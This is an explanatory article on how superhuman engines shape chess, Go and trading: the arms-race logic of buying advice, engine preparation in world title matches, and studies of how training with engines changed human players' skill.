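# What superior AI advisors did to chess, sport and trading

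## How can an AI advisor change a contest?

An AI advisor is a machine that recommends actions to a competitor, who may accept or reject them. Chess and Go players, professional sports teams and financial traders have competed for years with help from machines that outperform them at part or all of the task. Sometimes every rival has had similar help, but at other times only some have had it, and rule-makers have had to decide whether to allow it.

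Chess and trading have very different rules on using machines. The night before a game, a chess player may ask an engine (a program that evaluates positions and recommends moves) how to meet the opponent's favourite opening. Asking the same question during the game is cheating. *Article 11* of the International Chess Federation's Laws (FIDE, 2022), in force since January 2023, applies to games over the board. It bars players during play from using notes, advice or other sources of information, and from having in the venue any electronic device that the arbiter has not approved. A player who evidently carries one loses the game, unless the event has set a milder penalty. A trading firm, by contrast, may let its algorithm buy and sell all day without anyone approving the individual orders.

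### Preparation, live advice and delegation

Preparation is advice that a competitor obtains before a contest and carries into it in memory or in plans. Its value depends on the contest going the way the competitor expected. If a chess player memorises an engine's replies twenty moves deep and the opponent deviates at move nine, most of that work is wasted. Still, top games stay predictable for a long stretch. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) measured how well elite players choose their moves, and excluded the first ten moves of every game because those are usually well-known theory.

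Live advice is advice a competitor gets during the contest. The machine evaluates the current position on the board, so the player doesn't have to predict or remember anything. A player who follows every recommendation plays at the machine's strength, regardless of their own ability.

Delegation means letting the machine act without a person approving each decision. People still choose the algorithm, set its limits and decide when to switch it off, but they do so ahead of time. This makes decisions faster, which matters a great deal in a market where a price can go out of date in a tiny fraction of a second, but people lose the chance to catch a bad decision before it takes effect. In practice, delegation can differ little from live advice. A manager who approves two hundred recommendations an hour without reading them is officially taking advice but has effectively delegated the decisions.

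Chess probably allows engines in preparation but bans them during games partly because the ban during games is easier to enforce. FIDE allows an arbiter to inspect a player's clothes, bags and body, but an arbiter can't inspect what a player has memorized, and a ban on preparation would have to govern what players do at home.

### Measuring an edge

Chess has an unusually good instrument for expressing how much an advantage is worth. The Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0:

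expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. The expected score is 0.5 when d = 0, 0.64 when d = 100, and 0.91 when d = 400. At d = 400, the player is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and another 400 rating points would multiply that ratio by ten.

The top human chess players have similar ratings. In the December list reported in ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Magnus Carlsen leads with 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind. The Elo formula gives Carlsen an expected score of 0.52 against either of them. By the same formula, an advisor that raised a player's expected score against an equal from 0.5 to 0.7 would be worth about 147 rating points, more than twelve times Carlsen's lead.

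The formula uses only the differences between players' ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone in a pool would change no prediction. This matters only when someone wants to compare two pools that never play each other.

### Forms of access gap

Rivals can have unequal access to advice in several ways, the most basic being that one of them has no advisor. Bilalić and colleagues describe two such cases from other researchers' work. In the 1980s, West German chess players had steady access to chess computers and Soviet players did not. Some thirty years later, Go players in the Korean army went without an open-source engine that their peers were training with. In both cases, the players with access improved more.

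When both sides have an advisor, one advisor may be better than the other. The engine tester Pohl (2026) played successive versions of Stockfish, a free chess engine, against the newest one, 3,000 games each. The version from June 2023 scored 36.9 percent against the version from September 2026, a difference of 94 points on Pohl's scale. (Pohl starts the games from openings chosen to reduce draws, which probably widens the gap.) The older version clearly lost, but it is much less clear that a person preparing with it would be at a disadvantage, since both versions are far stronger than any human opponent and will usually refute the same human mistakes.

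Computing power is separate from the quality of the program. The same engine examines more positions in the same time on a faster machine. A team checking thousands of opening lines before a match might need that speed, as might anyone who must have an answer in seconds, but a player with one question and a whole evening hardly needs it.

Using the advisor well also takes skill, which doesn't come with the software. Someone has to decide which positions to analyze, and which of the engine's suggestions a player can remember and then handle alone once the opponent departs from the prepared moves. Leading players hire seconds, strong players who help them prepare, partly for this work. So two rivals with the same software can still get unequal advice, and the richer one can pay to widen the gap.

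### Why both sides buy

Suppose two equally strong rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and an advisor costs 10. If only one rival has an advisor, that rival's probability of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The table shows one rival's expected winnings after paying for any advisor.

| | Rival has no advisor | Rival has an advisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does not buy | 50 | 30 |
| Buys | 60 | 40 |

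If the rival has no advisor, buying yields 60 instead of 50. If the rival has one, buying yields 40 instead of 30. Buying is better either way, so both buy. Their advantages cancel, so together they have spent 20 without changing the odds, and each ends with 40 instead of 50. This is the simplest form of an arms race, and game theorists call its structure a prisoner's dilemma.

More generally, if the prize is V, an advisor costs c, and being the only side with an advisor raises the chance of winning by e, each side buys one whenever eV is greater than c. Both then end up c worse off than if neither had bought. When the prize is large enough, both sides will buy even very expensive advice. With a prize of 1,000 and the same edge, both would buy an advisor costing 150, and each would finish with 350 on average instead of 500.

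With the same numbers, a competitor who already has the advisor expects 60 if the rival has none and 40 if the rival gets one too. Exclusivity is therefore worth 20, and it would be rational to pay up to that amount, twice the price of the advisor, to keep the rival from getting one. If the rival cannot afford the 10, the gap of 60 to 30 persists at no extra cost to the richer side.

The race can continue after one purchase. If a better advisor appears on the same terms, both sides have the same reason to buy it, because they can't recover what they have already spent. After five rounds each side has spent 50, which is all it could expect to win. Trading firms' spending on speed is often suggested as a real example of this pattern. A ban would put both sides back at 50, but either could then gain 10 by buying in secret, so the ban would work only as well as it was enforced.

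If the advisor is free (c = 0), both sides use it and both still expect 50, so the loss disappears. Their spending may then shift to whatever is still scarce, such as faster hardware or better seconds.

However, the model assumes a fixed prize and covers only who gets it. This is a large omission, because advice can also improve the play, the prices or the decisions themselves. Bilalić and colleagues found that elite chess moves grew steadily more accurate over roughly four decades in which engines grew stronger. Traders with better information may bring prices closer to what assets are worth, and a company that takes good advice may make a better product while trying to beat a competitor. If each side also gains a benefit b when both use advisors, each ends with 40 + b, and the race leaves both better off if b exceeds 10.

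Often, though, the benefit goes to people outside the contest. Two finalists in a chess match split the same prize fund however well they play, so their spending may leave them worse off while spectators get better games. Whether the money was wasted depends on whether one counts the spectators. Real rivals also seldom start level, although the model assumes they do, and advice may help the weaker one more than the stronger or the reverse.

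### Engine strength and price

The first chess computers reached the shops in 1977. According to Bilalić and colleagues, they played at expert level, so they were of little use to elite players. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, examining 200 million possibilities a second on purpose-built hardware. But Deep Blue did not serve as an advisor, because players could not train with it at home. For that reason, Bilalić and colleagues left it out when they compared human progress with the best computer of each year.

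By the late 1990s, chess programs on personal computers rivalled the world's best players, and by the early 2000s those players reported that they could no longer beat the best programs running on a standard PC. In about five years, help at world-champion level had gone from a corporate research project to a program a club player could run at home. The program itself became free with Stockfish, first released in 2008.

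An access gap opened again at the very top in December 2017. AlphaZero, a system from Google's AI company DeepMind, had learned chess by playing against itself, and it beat the version of Stockfish it faced by 28 wins to none, with 72 draws. DeepMind did not release the system, only ten of the games that month and some 200 more a year later, so grandmasters could study AlphaZero's play but could not use it to analyze their own positions. But in 2018 a volunteer project, Leela Chess Zero, made the same kind of engine available to everybody, and in 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network and retook first place. When the Stockfish team released version 16 in 2023, it described top engine chess as "firmly in the hands of teams embracing free and open-source software".

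That is still roughly the position. The Stockfish team released version 19 in September 2026, again as a free download, and measured a gain of up to 44 points over version 18. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, notes that users can also set the program to play at a chosen strength: 1500, for example, corresponds to a person a little beyond a beginner, and the highest setting, 3190, is already above the world champion. Paying does not obviously buy anything stronger. Fritz 21 is a commercial program, and it shares 24th place on one of the lists that Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, published for the engine-testing group CCRL. It stands there 160 points below the free Stockfish 18. (Buyers may of course want Fritz for its training features.)

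Hardware also matters much less than it once did. On Pohl's notebook computer, with 31 games running at once, Stockfish 19 examines about 500,000 positions a second in each game. Deep Blue examined about 400 times as many, but Stockfish 19 is a far stronger player. Most of its advantage must come from better software, which costs nothing to copy.

In November 2026, CCRL estimated Stockfish's rating at about 3650 when playing 40 moves in 15 minutes. That is 846 points above Carlsen's 2804, which gives the engine an expected score of 0.992 per game. Carlsen could expect less than one point from a hundred games, presumably from draws. Bilalić and colleagues, using older ratings and a gap of 700 points, put the engine's chance of winning a game at 99.9 percent. That is more lopsided than the Elo formula, which gives an expected score of 0.983 for that gap.

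None of these figures is precise. Engines now earn their ratings almost entirely against other engines, so the problem of separate pools applies here. Pohl writes that engine chess has had no human or "realistic" Elo numbers since engines became superhuman. Pohl's own scale, named "Celo" instead, puts Stockfish 19 at 3905. Banks lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one variant of chess with shuffled starting pieces and at 3829 in another. The historical ratings are also imprecise. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2026) covers 1985 to 2023, and its figures up to 2019 were read off a video. The size of the human deficit is therefore uncertain by some hundreds of points, though humans are clearly behind on all of these scales.

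Comparisons between engines on a single list are much more reliable, and the top engines have close ratings. On the second of those two lists, Stockfish 18 is first, 27 points ahead of the fifth engine. By the Elo formula, it would average 0.54 points per game against that engine. A player who prepared with the fifth-best engine would therefore be at very little disadvantage against one who prepared with the best.

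## What edge does engine preparation give when rivals own the same engines?

Any two contenders for the world chess championship can run Stockfish on a good computer and get nearly the same results for the same positions. Their teams still work for months before a match because they have to choose which positions to analyze, and neither side knows which ones the other has studied.

### From an opening to a memorised line

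Preparation begins with the seconds, who pick openings that suit their player and that the opponent seems not to know well. Viswanathan Anand described the work in ChessBase's *Anand in Playchess* (2010), an interview he gave after defending his world title against Veselin Topalov in Sofia. His four regular seconds held training camps in September and October 2009, and again in February and March 2010. Before an earlier match the team had tried giving each second a speciality, but by 2010 everybody looked at every problem. One second, Rustam Kasimdzhanov, took it on himself to look for faults in the team's preparation, and felt better once he had found some.

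The engines then search the chosen openings. Suppose the opponent has three replies worth considering at every turn, and the team prepares one answer to each. Ten moves deep, that makes 3^10 = 59,049 final positions. An engine that spends one minute on each needs 41 days, and no player could memorise the result. Both teams therefore have to leave most branches unstudied. This favours the player who plays the surprise move, because that player needs to study only one branch deeply, while the opponent would have to study all of them to be safe.

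Within a branch, the team looks for moves that are sound but hard to meet at the board, and these are often not the engine's first choice. Suppose White's best move gives an expected score of 0.55, and the opponent has studied it. Another move gives only 0.5 if the opponent finds the right reply, but 0.8 if the opponent misses it. If the opponent finds the reply with probability q, the second move is worth

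0.5q + 0.8(1 − q)

which is more than 0.55 whenever q is below 5/6. The second move is therefore the better choice unless the opponent will find the reply more than five times in six. But it works properly only once. After the game everyone can see the move, the rival's team can find the answer overnight with the same free engine, and q rises to almost 1.

The engine's evaluation doesn't include q. A human has to judge how difficult a position will feel to a particular opponent with the clock running, and this judgment is much of what a good second contributes. Anand found that human helpers could explain why a move was right, or tell him something about Topalov that might settle his choice between two moves. He complained that the engine "often doesn't tell you what you want". For example, a player looking for an improvement for White may get one for Black.

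Finally, the player has to learn the lines and practise the positions they lead to. Anand played many fast games against Magnus Carlsen, already the world's top-rated player, to try out openings he had hardly used before. Even then, a player may forget the lines. In the first game of the 2010 match, Anand played a king move one turn too early, which he called "simply a lapse of memory", and lost quickly.

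When both teams have engines this strong, neither can count on knowing a better move than the other could find at home. The edge comes from reaching a position the opponent hasn't studied, remembering what to do there, and saving time while the opponent works it out.

### Game 3 of the 2026 title match

Gukesh Dommaraju of India began defending the world chess title against Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan near Geneva on 24 November 2026. Both players have support teams. Sindarov's includes his compatriot Nodirbek Abdusattorov, according to ChessBase's *The hour of the seconds* (2026). The match has 14 games. Each player gets 120 minutes for the first 40 moves, with no extra seconds per move until move 41, according to Lichess' *FIDE World Chess Championship 2026 • Game 3* (2026). That is an average of three minutes a move.

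In game 3 Gukesh, playing Black, chose a very rare branch of the Berlin Defence, a popular and solid opening. Prokerala's *World Chess Championship* (2026) reports that he played his first 15 moves in about two minutes. That left him 118 minutes for the next 25, or 4.7 minutes each. Sindarov spent a long time on his opening moves and made his 40th with about eight seconds to spare.

Both players explained the gap the same way afterwards. Sindarov said his team had checked the line, "but not that deep", and that Gukesh seemed to know everything until move 15. The Pioneer's *Gukesh out-prepares Sindarov as third game ends in draw* (2026) also quotes Gukesh giving "a lot of credit to my team". In *Sindarov* (2026), the Uzbek news agency UZA's record of the press conference, Gukesh confirmed he had known all the moves up to his 15th and which plans suited the position after that.

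The preparation had worked about as well as preparation can, but the game was still drawn after 60 moves. Gukesh knew that his memorised line ended in a roughly equal position, so he needed a mistake from Sindarov to win. Sindarov nearly missed something when he was short of time, but he defended well. On move 29 Sindarov pushed a pawn, which Gukesh had not considered at all, and Gukesh had to find a defence without help. Sindarov expected a computer to rate the position equal whatever he played, but thought he had a small practical chance because Black's king stood awkwardly. An equal evaluation is based on perfect replies, so the position can still be difficult for either player, including the one who prepared it.

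Even a small edge of this kind is worth paying for. Each win in the match pays $200,000, and the players split the rest of the $2.5 million prize fund equally. Winning a game instead of drawing it leaves a player $100,000 better off, because the player would have received half of the $200,000 anyway. A prepared idea that turns a draw into a win one time in ten is worth an average of $10,000 in prize money, not counting the value of the title.

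In game 7, Gukesh again chose a rare set-up with Black, and Sindarov again faced a hard defence with little time left (Lichess, *WCC 2026 Round 7*, 2026). That game also ended in a draw.

The first 12 games produced four wins, and at least three of them had little to do with the opening. Gukesh lost game 5 by offering a queen trade that led to a losing endgame, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 5* (2026). He won game 11 from an objectively drawn endgame. In game 12 he had prepared a new idea for move 8, but Sindarov equalised easily, and Gukesh went wrong under time pressure and resigned after 33 moves. The possible exception is game 6, where Sindarov, with Black, gave up a rook for a less valuable piece on move 13 and won in 25 moves. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 6* (2026) compared his play to Garry Kasparov's attacking style. A sacrifice that early may well have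 come from home analysis, though Sindarov could also have found it at the board.

Sindarov led by two points with five games left on 5 December. Prokerala's *World Chess Championship* (2026) shows him ahead 7–5 after game 12 on 8 December, when he needed only one draw from the last two games to win the title. We can't confidently credit his team's preparation for the lead, because Gukesh had been in poor form for much of the year. Lichess's *2026 World Chess Championship Preview* (2026) records that Gukesh finished last at Norway Chess and in Chennai.

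### Anand, Topalov and the supercomputer

The best-known case of unequal computing power is Anand's 2010 match with Topalov. Just before the match, Anand's camp learnt that Topalov had a cluster of linked computers running a new version of Rybka, then the leading engine. According to the interviewer in ChessBase's *Anand's helpers in Sofia* (2010), the cluster had 112 processor cores, while Anand's machines had eight and later 16. ChessBase reported a rumour that the cluster cost €100,000, and Datta wrote in *CHESS #630* that Topalov's team "is said to have" spent more than €110,000 on it.

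That money reportedly also bought exclusive use of the new Rybka, whose publisher delayed the commercial release until 28 May, about two weeks after the match. If so, Topalov's side paid both to use the engine and to keep it from a rival.

Topalov also had access to a much larger machine. In Chess Daily News' *Interview with Topalov*, he said the Bulgarian prime minister had let his team use a state-owned IBM supercomputer, a Blue Gene/P with 8,192 processors. ChessBase described it as a Blue Gene/L with 8,792 processors and a speed of around 500 trillion operations per second. Topalov's figures are more plausible, because the processor counts of these machines were usually powers of two, as 8,192 is. That many Blue Gene/P processors could manage about 28 trillion operations per second at most, so ChessBase's speed figure looks far too high. Whatever the machine's speed, Topalov said that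 no existing chess program could run on it. His manager assembled a team of experts to create one, but it is unclear how good it was or how much of his preparation came from it.

If the work divides perfectly among the cores, the 112-core cluster alone would do in one hour what eight cores do in 14, and would finish the 41-day search in the earlier example in three days. But each extra move of depth triples the number of positions, so the cluster would get less than two and a half moves deeper in the same time. In practice the gain is smaller, because clusters lose some of their speed to coordination. The extra speed matters most when time is short, such as on the night between two games.

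Anand responded partly by borrowing a powerful computer for the match from people connected with the rival engine Hiarcs. His team used it to check the most critical lines. The team also steered away from positions that a computer could analyse to the end. Late in the match it began using each opening for only one game, so that Topalov's team had no time to prepare against it with its computers. Anand prepared another opening on a rest day before the final game and won with it.

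Anand won the match 6½–5½ (FIDE, 2010). Topalov said he had dominated the openings whenever he had White, and cited the first game as the clearest proof. But Anand mixed up his moves in that game, so it mostly reflects a lapse of memory and is weak evidence that the hardware helped Topalov.

Besides his four seconds, Anand had help from Carlsen, Kasparov, Vladimir Kramnik and the young Anish Giri. Kramnik, who had played world championship matches against both Kasparov and Topalov, supplied ideas by Skype during the match. Anand called these helpers his "human cluster". He had less computing power than Topalov but probably better people, and a single match decided by one point can't separate the two effects. At most, it shows that a large hardware advantage was not decisive. Such an advantage would probably matter less today, when a notebook computer runs an engine far stronger than anything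 available in 2010.

### Do engines cause draws?

In 2018 Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana played 12 classical games for the world title and drew all of them. Carlsen then kept the title by winning three rapid games in a row. Many people blamed engines for the draws. Good preparation helps Black neutralise White's advantage of moving first, and better moves from both sides leave fewer mistakes to punish.

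Title matches offer a small test. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played five between 1984 and 1990, before programs were strong enough to help either player much. The table compares those five with the ten title matches from 2010 onwards, excluding tie-break games.

| Title matches | Classical games | Draws | Share drawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kasparov–Karpov, 1984–1990 (five matches) | 144 | 104 | 72% |
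| 2010–2018 (six matches) | 69 | 53 | 77% |
| 2021–2026 (four matches, the last up to game 12) | 51 | 32 | 63% |

The ten recent matches have a combined draw rate of 71 percent, almost the same as that of Kasparov and Karpov. The rate was also lower after 2018, although engines had become stronger. That drop could easily be chance, because the samples are small and the margin of error with 51 games is about 13 percentage points either way. Still, if engines pushed elite players steadily towards draws, the last row should show a higher draw rate.

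The 2018 match is still an outlier. At a draw rate of 71 percent, 12 draws in a row would happen in about one match in 60. Carlsen and Caruana were only three rating points apart, which made draws more likely than usual, and Carlsen chose at least one of them. In the last game he offered a draw from a better position with more time on his clock, apparently because he trusted himself in the faster tie-breaks.

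None of this proves that engines have no effect. Kasparov and Karpov were unusually well matched, so 24 of their draws could have a different cause from 24 draws today. Engines may also cause some draws and prevent others. They help defenders, but they also supply rare, playable lines like those Gukesh used in games 3 and 7 to avoid a quiet draw. Correspondence players, who are allowed to use engines on every move, draw nearly all of their top games, but they get advice during the game and don't need to remember anything.

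### Shuffling the pieces

The most direct way to counter opening preparation is to change the starting position. In Chess960, which Bobby Fischer introduced in 1996 and organisers now often call Freestyle chess, a random draw sets the order of White's back-row pieces, and Black's pieces mirror them. The two bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours and the king must stand between the rooks, which leaves 960 possible starting positions.

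Engines play shuffled positions at a superhuman level too, and a team could in principle prepare for all 960 of them. But at one day per position, that would take more than two and a half years, and each position would have only a 1 in 960 chance of coming up in a given game. Players learn the position shortly before they start, so the rule in effect takes away the months in which they could use the engines' advice. It is also easier to enforce than a ban on preparation, because nobody needs to check what players do at home.

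If players could consult an engine between the draw and the first move, a faster computer would again give an edge, because they would have only minutes to use it. It gives no such edge over a winter of training camps. Organisers therefore still have to control devices in those minutes.

Elite players took up the format in earnest in 2025, when Freestyle Chess, a company Carlsen co-founded, ran a series of tournaments. Vincent Keymer won the first, at Weissenhaus in Germany, Carlsen won in Paris and Levon Aronian won in Las Vegas. When the series began, Freestyle Chess wanted to award its own world title, and FIDE objected that it had no right to. The two sides settled a year later. World Chess (2026) reported that January that they had agreed to hold the first official FIDE Freestyle Chess World Championship at Weissenhaus from 13 to 15 February 2026.

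Carlsen and other supporters like the format because players have to think for themselves from the first move. A reader commenting on Topalov's 2010 interview had made the same case much earlier, arguing that fans would see more variety and would know that two people were choosing the moves. The reader also noted that draughts tournament organisers had started assigning openings once players knew that too many of them led to draws.

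Shuffling the starting position mainly hurts players who have put years into their openings, and the seconds they employ. It also makes some real understanding less useful. In game 3 Gukesh benefited from knowing which plans suited his pawn structure, and he even knew a 1988 game of Boris Spassky's with a similar position. Such knowledge helps less in the early moves of a shuffled game, so strong players may play those moves more clumsily. White's advantage also varies between starting positions, which can make a single game less fair. Playing each position twice with colours reversed would correct this but double the number of games.

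## Did engines narrow or widen the gap between players?

Opening preparation helps in positions that a player's team has studied. Regular practice with an engine may also make the player better in positions nobody has studied, and that skill lasts after the match. Whether engines narrow or widen the gap between players then depends on who can get one and who learns most from it. In the first years of chess computers, access depended largely on politics.

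### Chess computers and the Iron Curtain

Chess computers spread quickly in Western Europe after 1977. Worldwide sales were about 300,000 in 1979 and 1.4 million in 1981. Soviet players could hardly get one, because no Soviet factory made a competitive model and a Western embargo on electronics kept most imports out until the late 1980s.

Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, treated this delay as a natural experiment, a situation in which outside events give one group something that another group doesn't get. Using data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games, they found that access to chess computers made players stronger.

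Gaessler and Piezunka used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Comparing Western and Soviet players' ratings directly would reveal little, since the Soviet Union had a much stronger chess tradition to begin with. Suppose the average Western player rises from 2200 to 2230 after 1977, while the average Soviet player rises from 2250 to 2269. The Soviet gain of 19 points suggests that players were improving anyway, so subtracting it from the Western gain of 30 leaves 11 points for the computers. This works only if the two groups would have improved equally without computers.

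With many players and years, the same idea becomes a regression:

rating of player i in year t = αᵢ + β × access + age effect + δₜ

αᵢ is the player's own baseline, and δₜ covers whatever changed for everybody in year t. The age effect accounts for players improving when young and declining later. Access is 1 if the player's region had chess computers that year and 0 otherwise, so β is the gain from access. In their working paper, which covers 19,285 players, Gaessler and Piezunka estimate β at about 11 Elo points, with a margin of error of roughly six points either way. An 11-point gain raises a player's expected score against a former equal from 0.5 to 0.516. The published version of the paper may differ slightly.

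The effect on people who trained with a computer was probably larger. Gaessler and Piezunka knew where players lived but not whether they used a computer. In a 1987 survey, only about 1.5 million of an estimated 9 million West German chess players had one. Tournament players were presumably more likely to have one. If half of them trained with a computer and the rest gained nothing, the gain per user would be 22 points.

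Elo ratings may also understate the improvement, since they don't reflect gains shared by a whole pool of players. Western and Soviet players met fairly often at international tournaments, which limits the problem. In those games, access to computers raised the chance of winning by about 6 percentage points, more than a gain of 11 rating points would normally produce.

The timing fits the explanation well. The two regions followed similar trends before 1977, Western players pulled ahead while only they had computers, and the difference faded after 1989. The estimated effect is 14 points using data from 1970 to 1988, when only the West gained access, and 9 points using data from 1977 to 2000, when the Soviet side caught up.

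Still, other things changed at about the same time. Bobby Fischer's world title in 1972 had set off a chess boom in the West, and the clubs and coaching that followed may have produced stronger players a few years later. After 1989, Soviet players could travel more easily and play more foreign opponents.

Gaessler and Piezunka looked for evidence that the computers themselves improved players' chess. Early chess computers always opened with the same move as White, so they were better training partners when the human played White. Players who trained with them should therefore have improved more with White than with Black. The researchers measured average centipawn loss, which is how far a player's moves fall short of an engine's best move, in hundredths of a pawn. Access to the computers reduced this loss by 0.7 with White and 0.4 with Black. Only the White reduction is statistically significant,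 but the difference between the two reductions is not, so the comparison adds little evidence that the computers were responsible.

### Who caught up, and what they missed

The gains went mainly to players who were weaker than the best machine on sale that year. Gaessler and Piezunka estimate that the first models played like amateurs at best, below the expert level that Bilalić and colleagues give. Amateur-level machines were little use to most tournament players, but stronger models became useful to more of them each year. When Gaessler and Piezunka repeated the analysis as if the machines were 250 or 500 points stronger, the effect shrank and often disappeared. This is what one would expect if a computer has to be stronger than its user to help.

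Players who were short of human opponents also gained more. Gaessler and Piezunka counted the chess events per player in each country over the previous five years. Where this number was one standard deviation higher, players gained about 25 percent less from access to useful machines. Players with this access also entered fewer tournaments, presumably because they could practise at home.

Both results suggest that computers should narrow the gap between players, and Gaessler and Piezunka conclude that they did. Their direct evidence is weaker. Between 1980 and 1988, the standard deviation of ratings, which measures their spread, rose by 7.1 points in Western Europe and by 14.8 in the Soviet Union. The gap between Western players therefore grew about half as fast as the gap between Soviet players, but it still grew. It is also unclear whether the comparison follows the same people, because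 Gaessler and Piezunka describe them in one place as players active throughout the 1980s and in another as those active in 1980 and those active in 1988. If the second description is right, newcomers could explain part of the difference.

Training with a computer also had a drawback. Computers don't get tired or lose concentration, so players who train against them see fewer sudden mistakes and get less practice at exploiting them. Gaessler and Piezunka tested this on 93,306 games between players from the two regions. They counted the moves with the largest centipawn losses as blunders. A blunder by the opponent raised the chance of winning by 32.4 percentage points for players without access to computers, but by only 29.6 points for players with access.

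Access still raised the chance of winning, by 7.7 points in games where the opponent did not blunder and by 4.9 points in games where the opponent did. Some of this difference may also be a ceiling effect, since a player who already wins more often has less to gain from a blunder. In *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*, INSEAD Knowledge's summary of the published article, Gaessler and Piezunka recommend combining machine training with practice against people.

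### The chess elite

If a machine mainly helps players weaker than itself, the best players should gain last. Bilalić and colleagues followed three groups from 1985 to 2021: each year's top 20 players, the top 20 under the age of 20, and the top 20 over 65. They compared more than 11.6 million decisions, including the opponents' moves, with the choices of Stockfish 16.

The top 20 players played at a fairly constant level until the mid-1990s, improved until the early 2010s, and then levelled off. The best engine players could buy reached the level of the top humans between about 2002 and 2006, so the improvement began a little before that. Over the whole period, the correlation between the accuracy of the top 20 and the strength of the best engine was 0.75. But any two things that rise over the same decades will be correlated, so this is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement.

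Bilalić and colleagues also looked for sudden jumps in accuracy. They fitted models with and without breaks in the trend and compared how well each predicted data points they had left out. The accuracy of the top 20 had no clear break, but that of the juniors jumped around 1999 and then kept rising. The gap between the two groups narrowed during the 2000s but widened again at the end of the period. The record age for the youngest grandmaster also fell, from 15 years and 4 months in 1991 to 12 years and 7 months by 2002.

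The juniors were about 200 rating points weaker than the top players, so engines became useful to them earlier. They were also young, and may have found it easier to build their whole way of studying around a computer. Bilalić and colleagues can't separate age from skill here, and suggest studying older players of the same strength. (The players over 65 improved suddenly in the mid-2010s, but the early data on them are so sparse that the jump may not be real.)

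The gains at the top were small. Between the mid-1990s and 2010, the share of the top 20 players' moves that matched the engine's choice rose by about 2 percent. An earlier study by Strittmatter and colleagues found a rise of more than 8 percent, but it covered only world champions and their opponents.

The neural-network engines of the late 2010s made no visible difference to the top 20. Bilalić and colleagues point out that the older engines were already much stronger than any human and that the new ones added less than 30 Elo points. Accuracy even fell in 2020 and 2021, possibly because of shorter time limits and the pandemic.

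However, accuracy may miss part of what players learned from these engines. Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his "hero" and began to sacrifice pieces more often for long-term advantages. He went 125 games without a loss between 2018 and 2020, but his accuracy in those years was somewhat below its 2012–2013 peak. Moves chosen to trouble a human opponent rather than match the engine count as small errors by this measure.

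*Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalić and Vaci, 2024), an earlier conference abstract by two of the three authors, reported a different result. Using 2.8 million decisions, it described two substantial improvements among top players. The first came with personal computers and the internet in the late 1990s. The second came with neural engines in the late 2010s, when it claimed that adult elite players gained a great deal. In the full article, which uses four times as many decisions, the second improvement is absent and the first appears only among juniors. The article's introduction still makes the old claim, and Bilalić and colleagues do not explain the change. The larger sample is a likely reason, and the later result deserves more weight.

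### Go before and after open engines

Go is a better place to look for the effect of neural engines, because its best players had much more to learn. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. Bilalić and colleagues cite ratings of about 2000 for the best program before DeepMind's, almost 4000 for the best human, and more than 5000 for AlphaZero. In March 2016 an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion.

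At first, professionals could only study the moves AlphaGo had played. From October 2017, open-source engines such as Leela Zero let them analyse any position, see the estimated chance of winning after each move, and try out alternatives. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used this delay to ask what players need in order to learn from a machine. For every move they calculated

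gap = V(position after the engine's move) − V(position after the player's move)

where V is the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning. A gap of zero means that the player chose as well as the engine. Across 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals between 2014 and early 2020, the average gap was 3.5 percentage points.

The players did not improve meaningfully in the 19 months when they could only watch AlphaGo, but they did after the open engines arrived. Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from seeing a machine's reasoning and much less from seeing only its actions. That is plausible, but the open engines also let players check their own games for the first time. Players gained both abilities at once, so the timing can't show which one mattered. Some players may also have needed a year or more to absorb what they saw in AlphaGo's games.

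Choi and colleagues, whose study Bilalić and colleagues summarise, also tie the improvement to a free engine, but they date its release to early 2017. Move quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the total gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. The Korean army players who had no engine made no significant progress in the same period, which suggests that access itself mattered, although military service may also have limited their other training.

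### New moves and fewer patterns

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether players improved simply by memorising what the engine recommends. They analysed 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game, and scored each move with KataGo, another open-source engine. Move quality changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose sharply.

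Professionals also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues calculated a novelty score for each game by finding the first move that produced a sequence never seen before in their data and subtracting its number from 60. If the first nine moves repeat an old game and the tenth does not, the score is 50. The score had tended to fall over the decades, because a growing archive makes it harder to play something new, but it jumped after AlphaGo.

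New moves also became much better. Before AlphaGo, the first new move of a game scored on average 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards it scored 0.09 points lower.

Several results suggest that the professionals did not improve through memorisation alone. About 60 percent of their moves differed from the engine's choice, and these moves improved too, as did their replies when an opponent had just departed from the engine's recommendations. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99 percent of games have reached a new sequence by move 21. Still, a position that is new as a whole can contain familiar parts. Go players memorise standard sequences for the corners, and someone who learned better ones from an engine could use them in games that were new overall. Memorisation may therefore explain more of the improvement than these results suggest.

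The same point helps explain how novelty can rise while variety falls. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that links AI in board games to better and more novel moves, but also to convergence on fewer patterns. If many players adopt the same few corner sequences and combine them in different ways, most of their games will still count as new, but their choices will be more alike and probably easier for a rival to prepare for.

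Cerioli and colleagues studied how complicated professional Go games have become. They treat groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network. Two points have a strong link if they are close together and a randomly placed extra stone tends to change the engine's forecast for both. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths measures what they call strategic tension. When it is high, one move can affect the fate of many groups at once.

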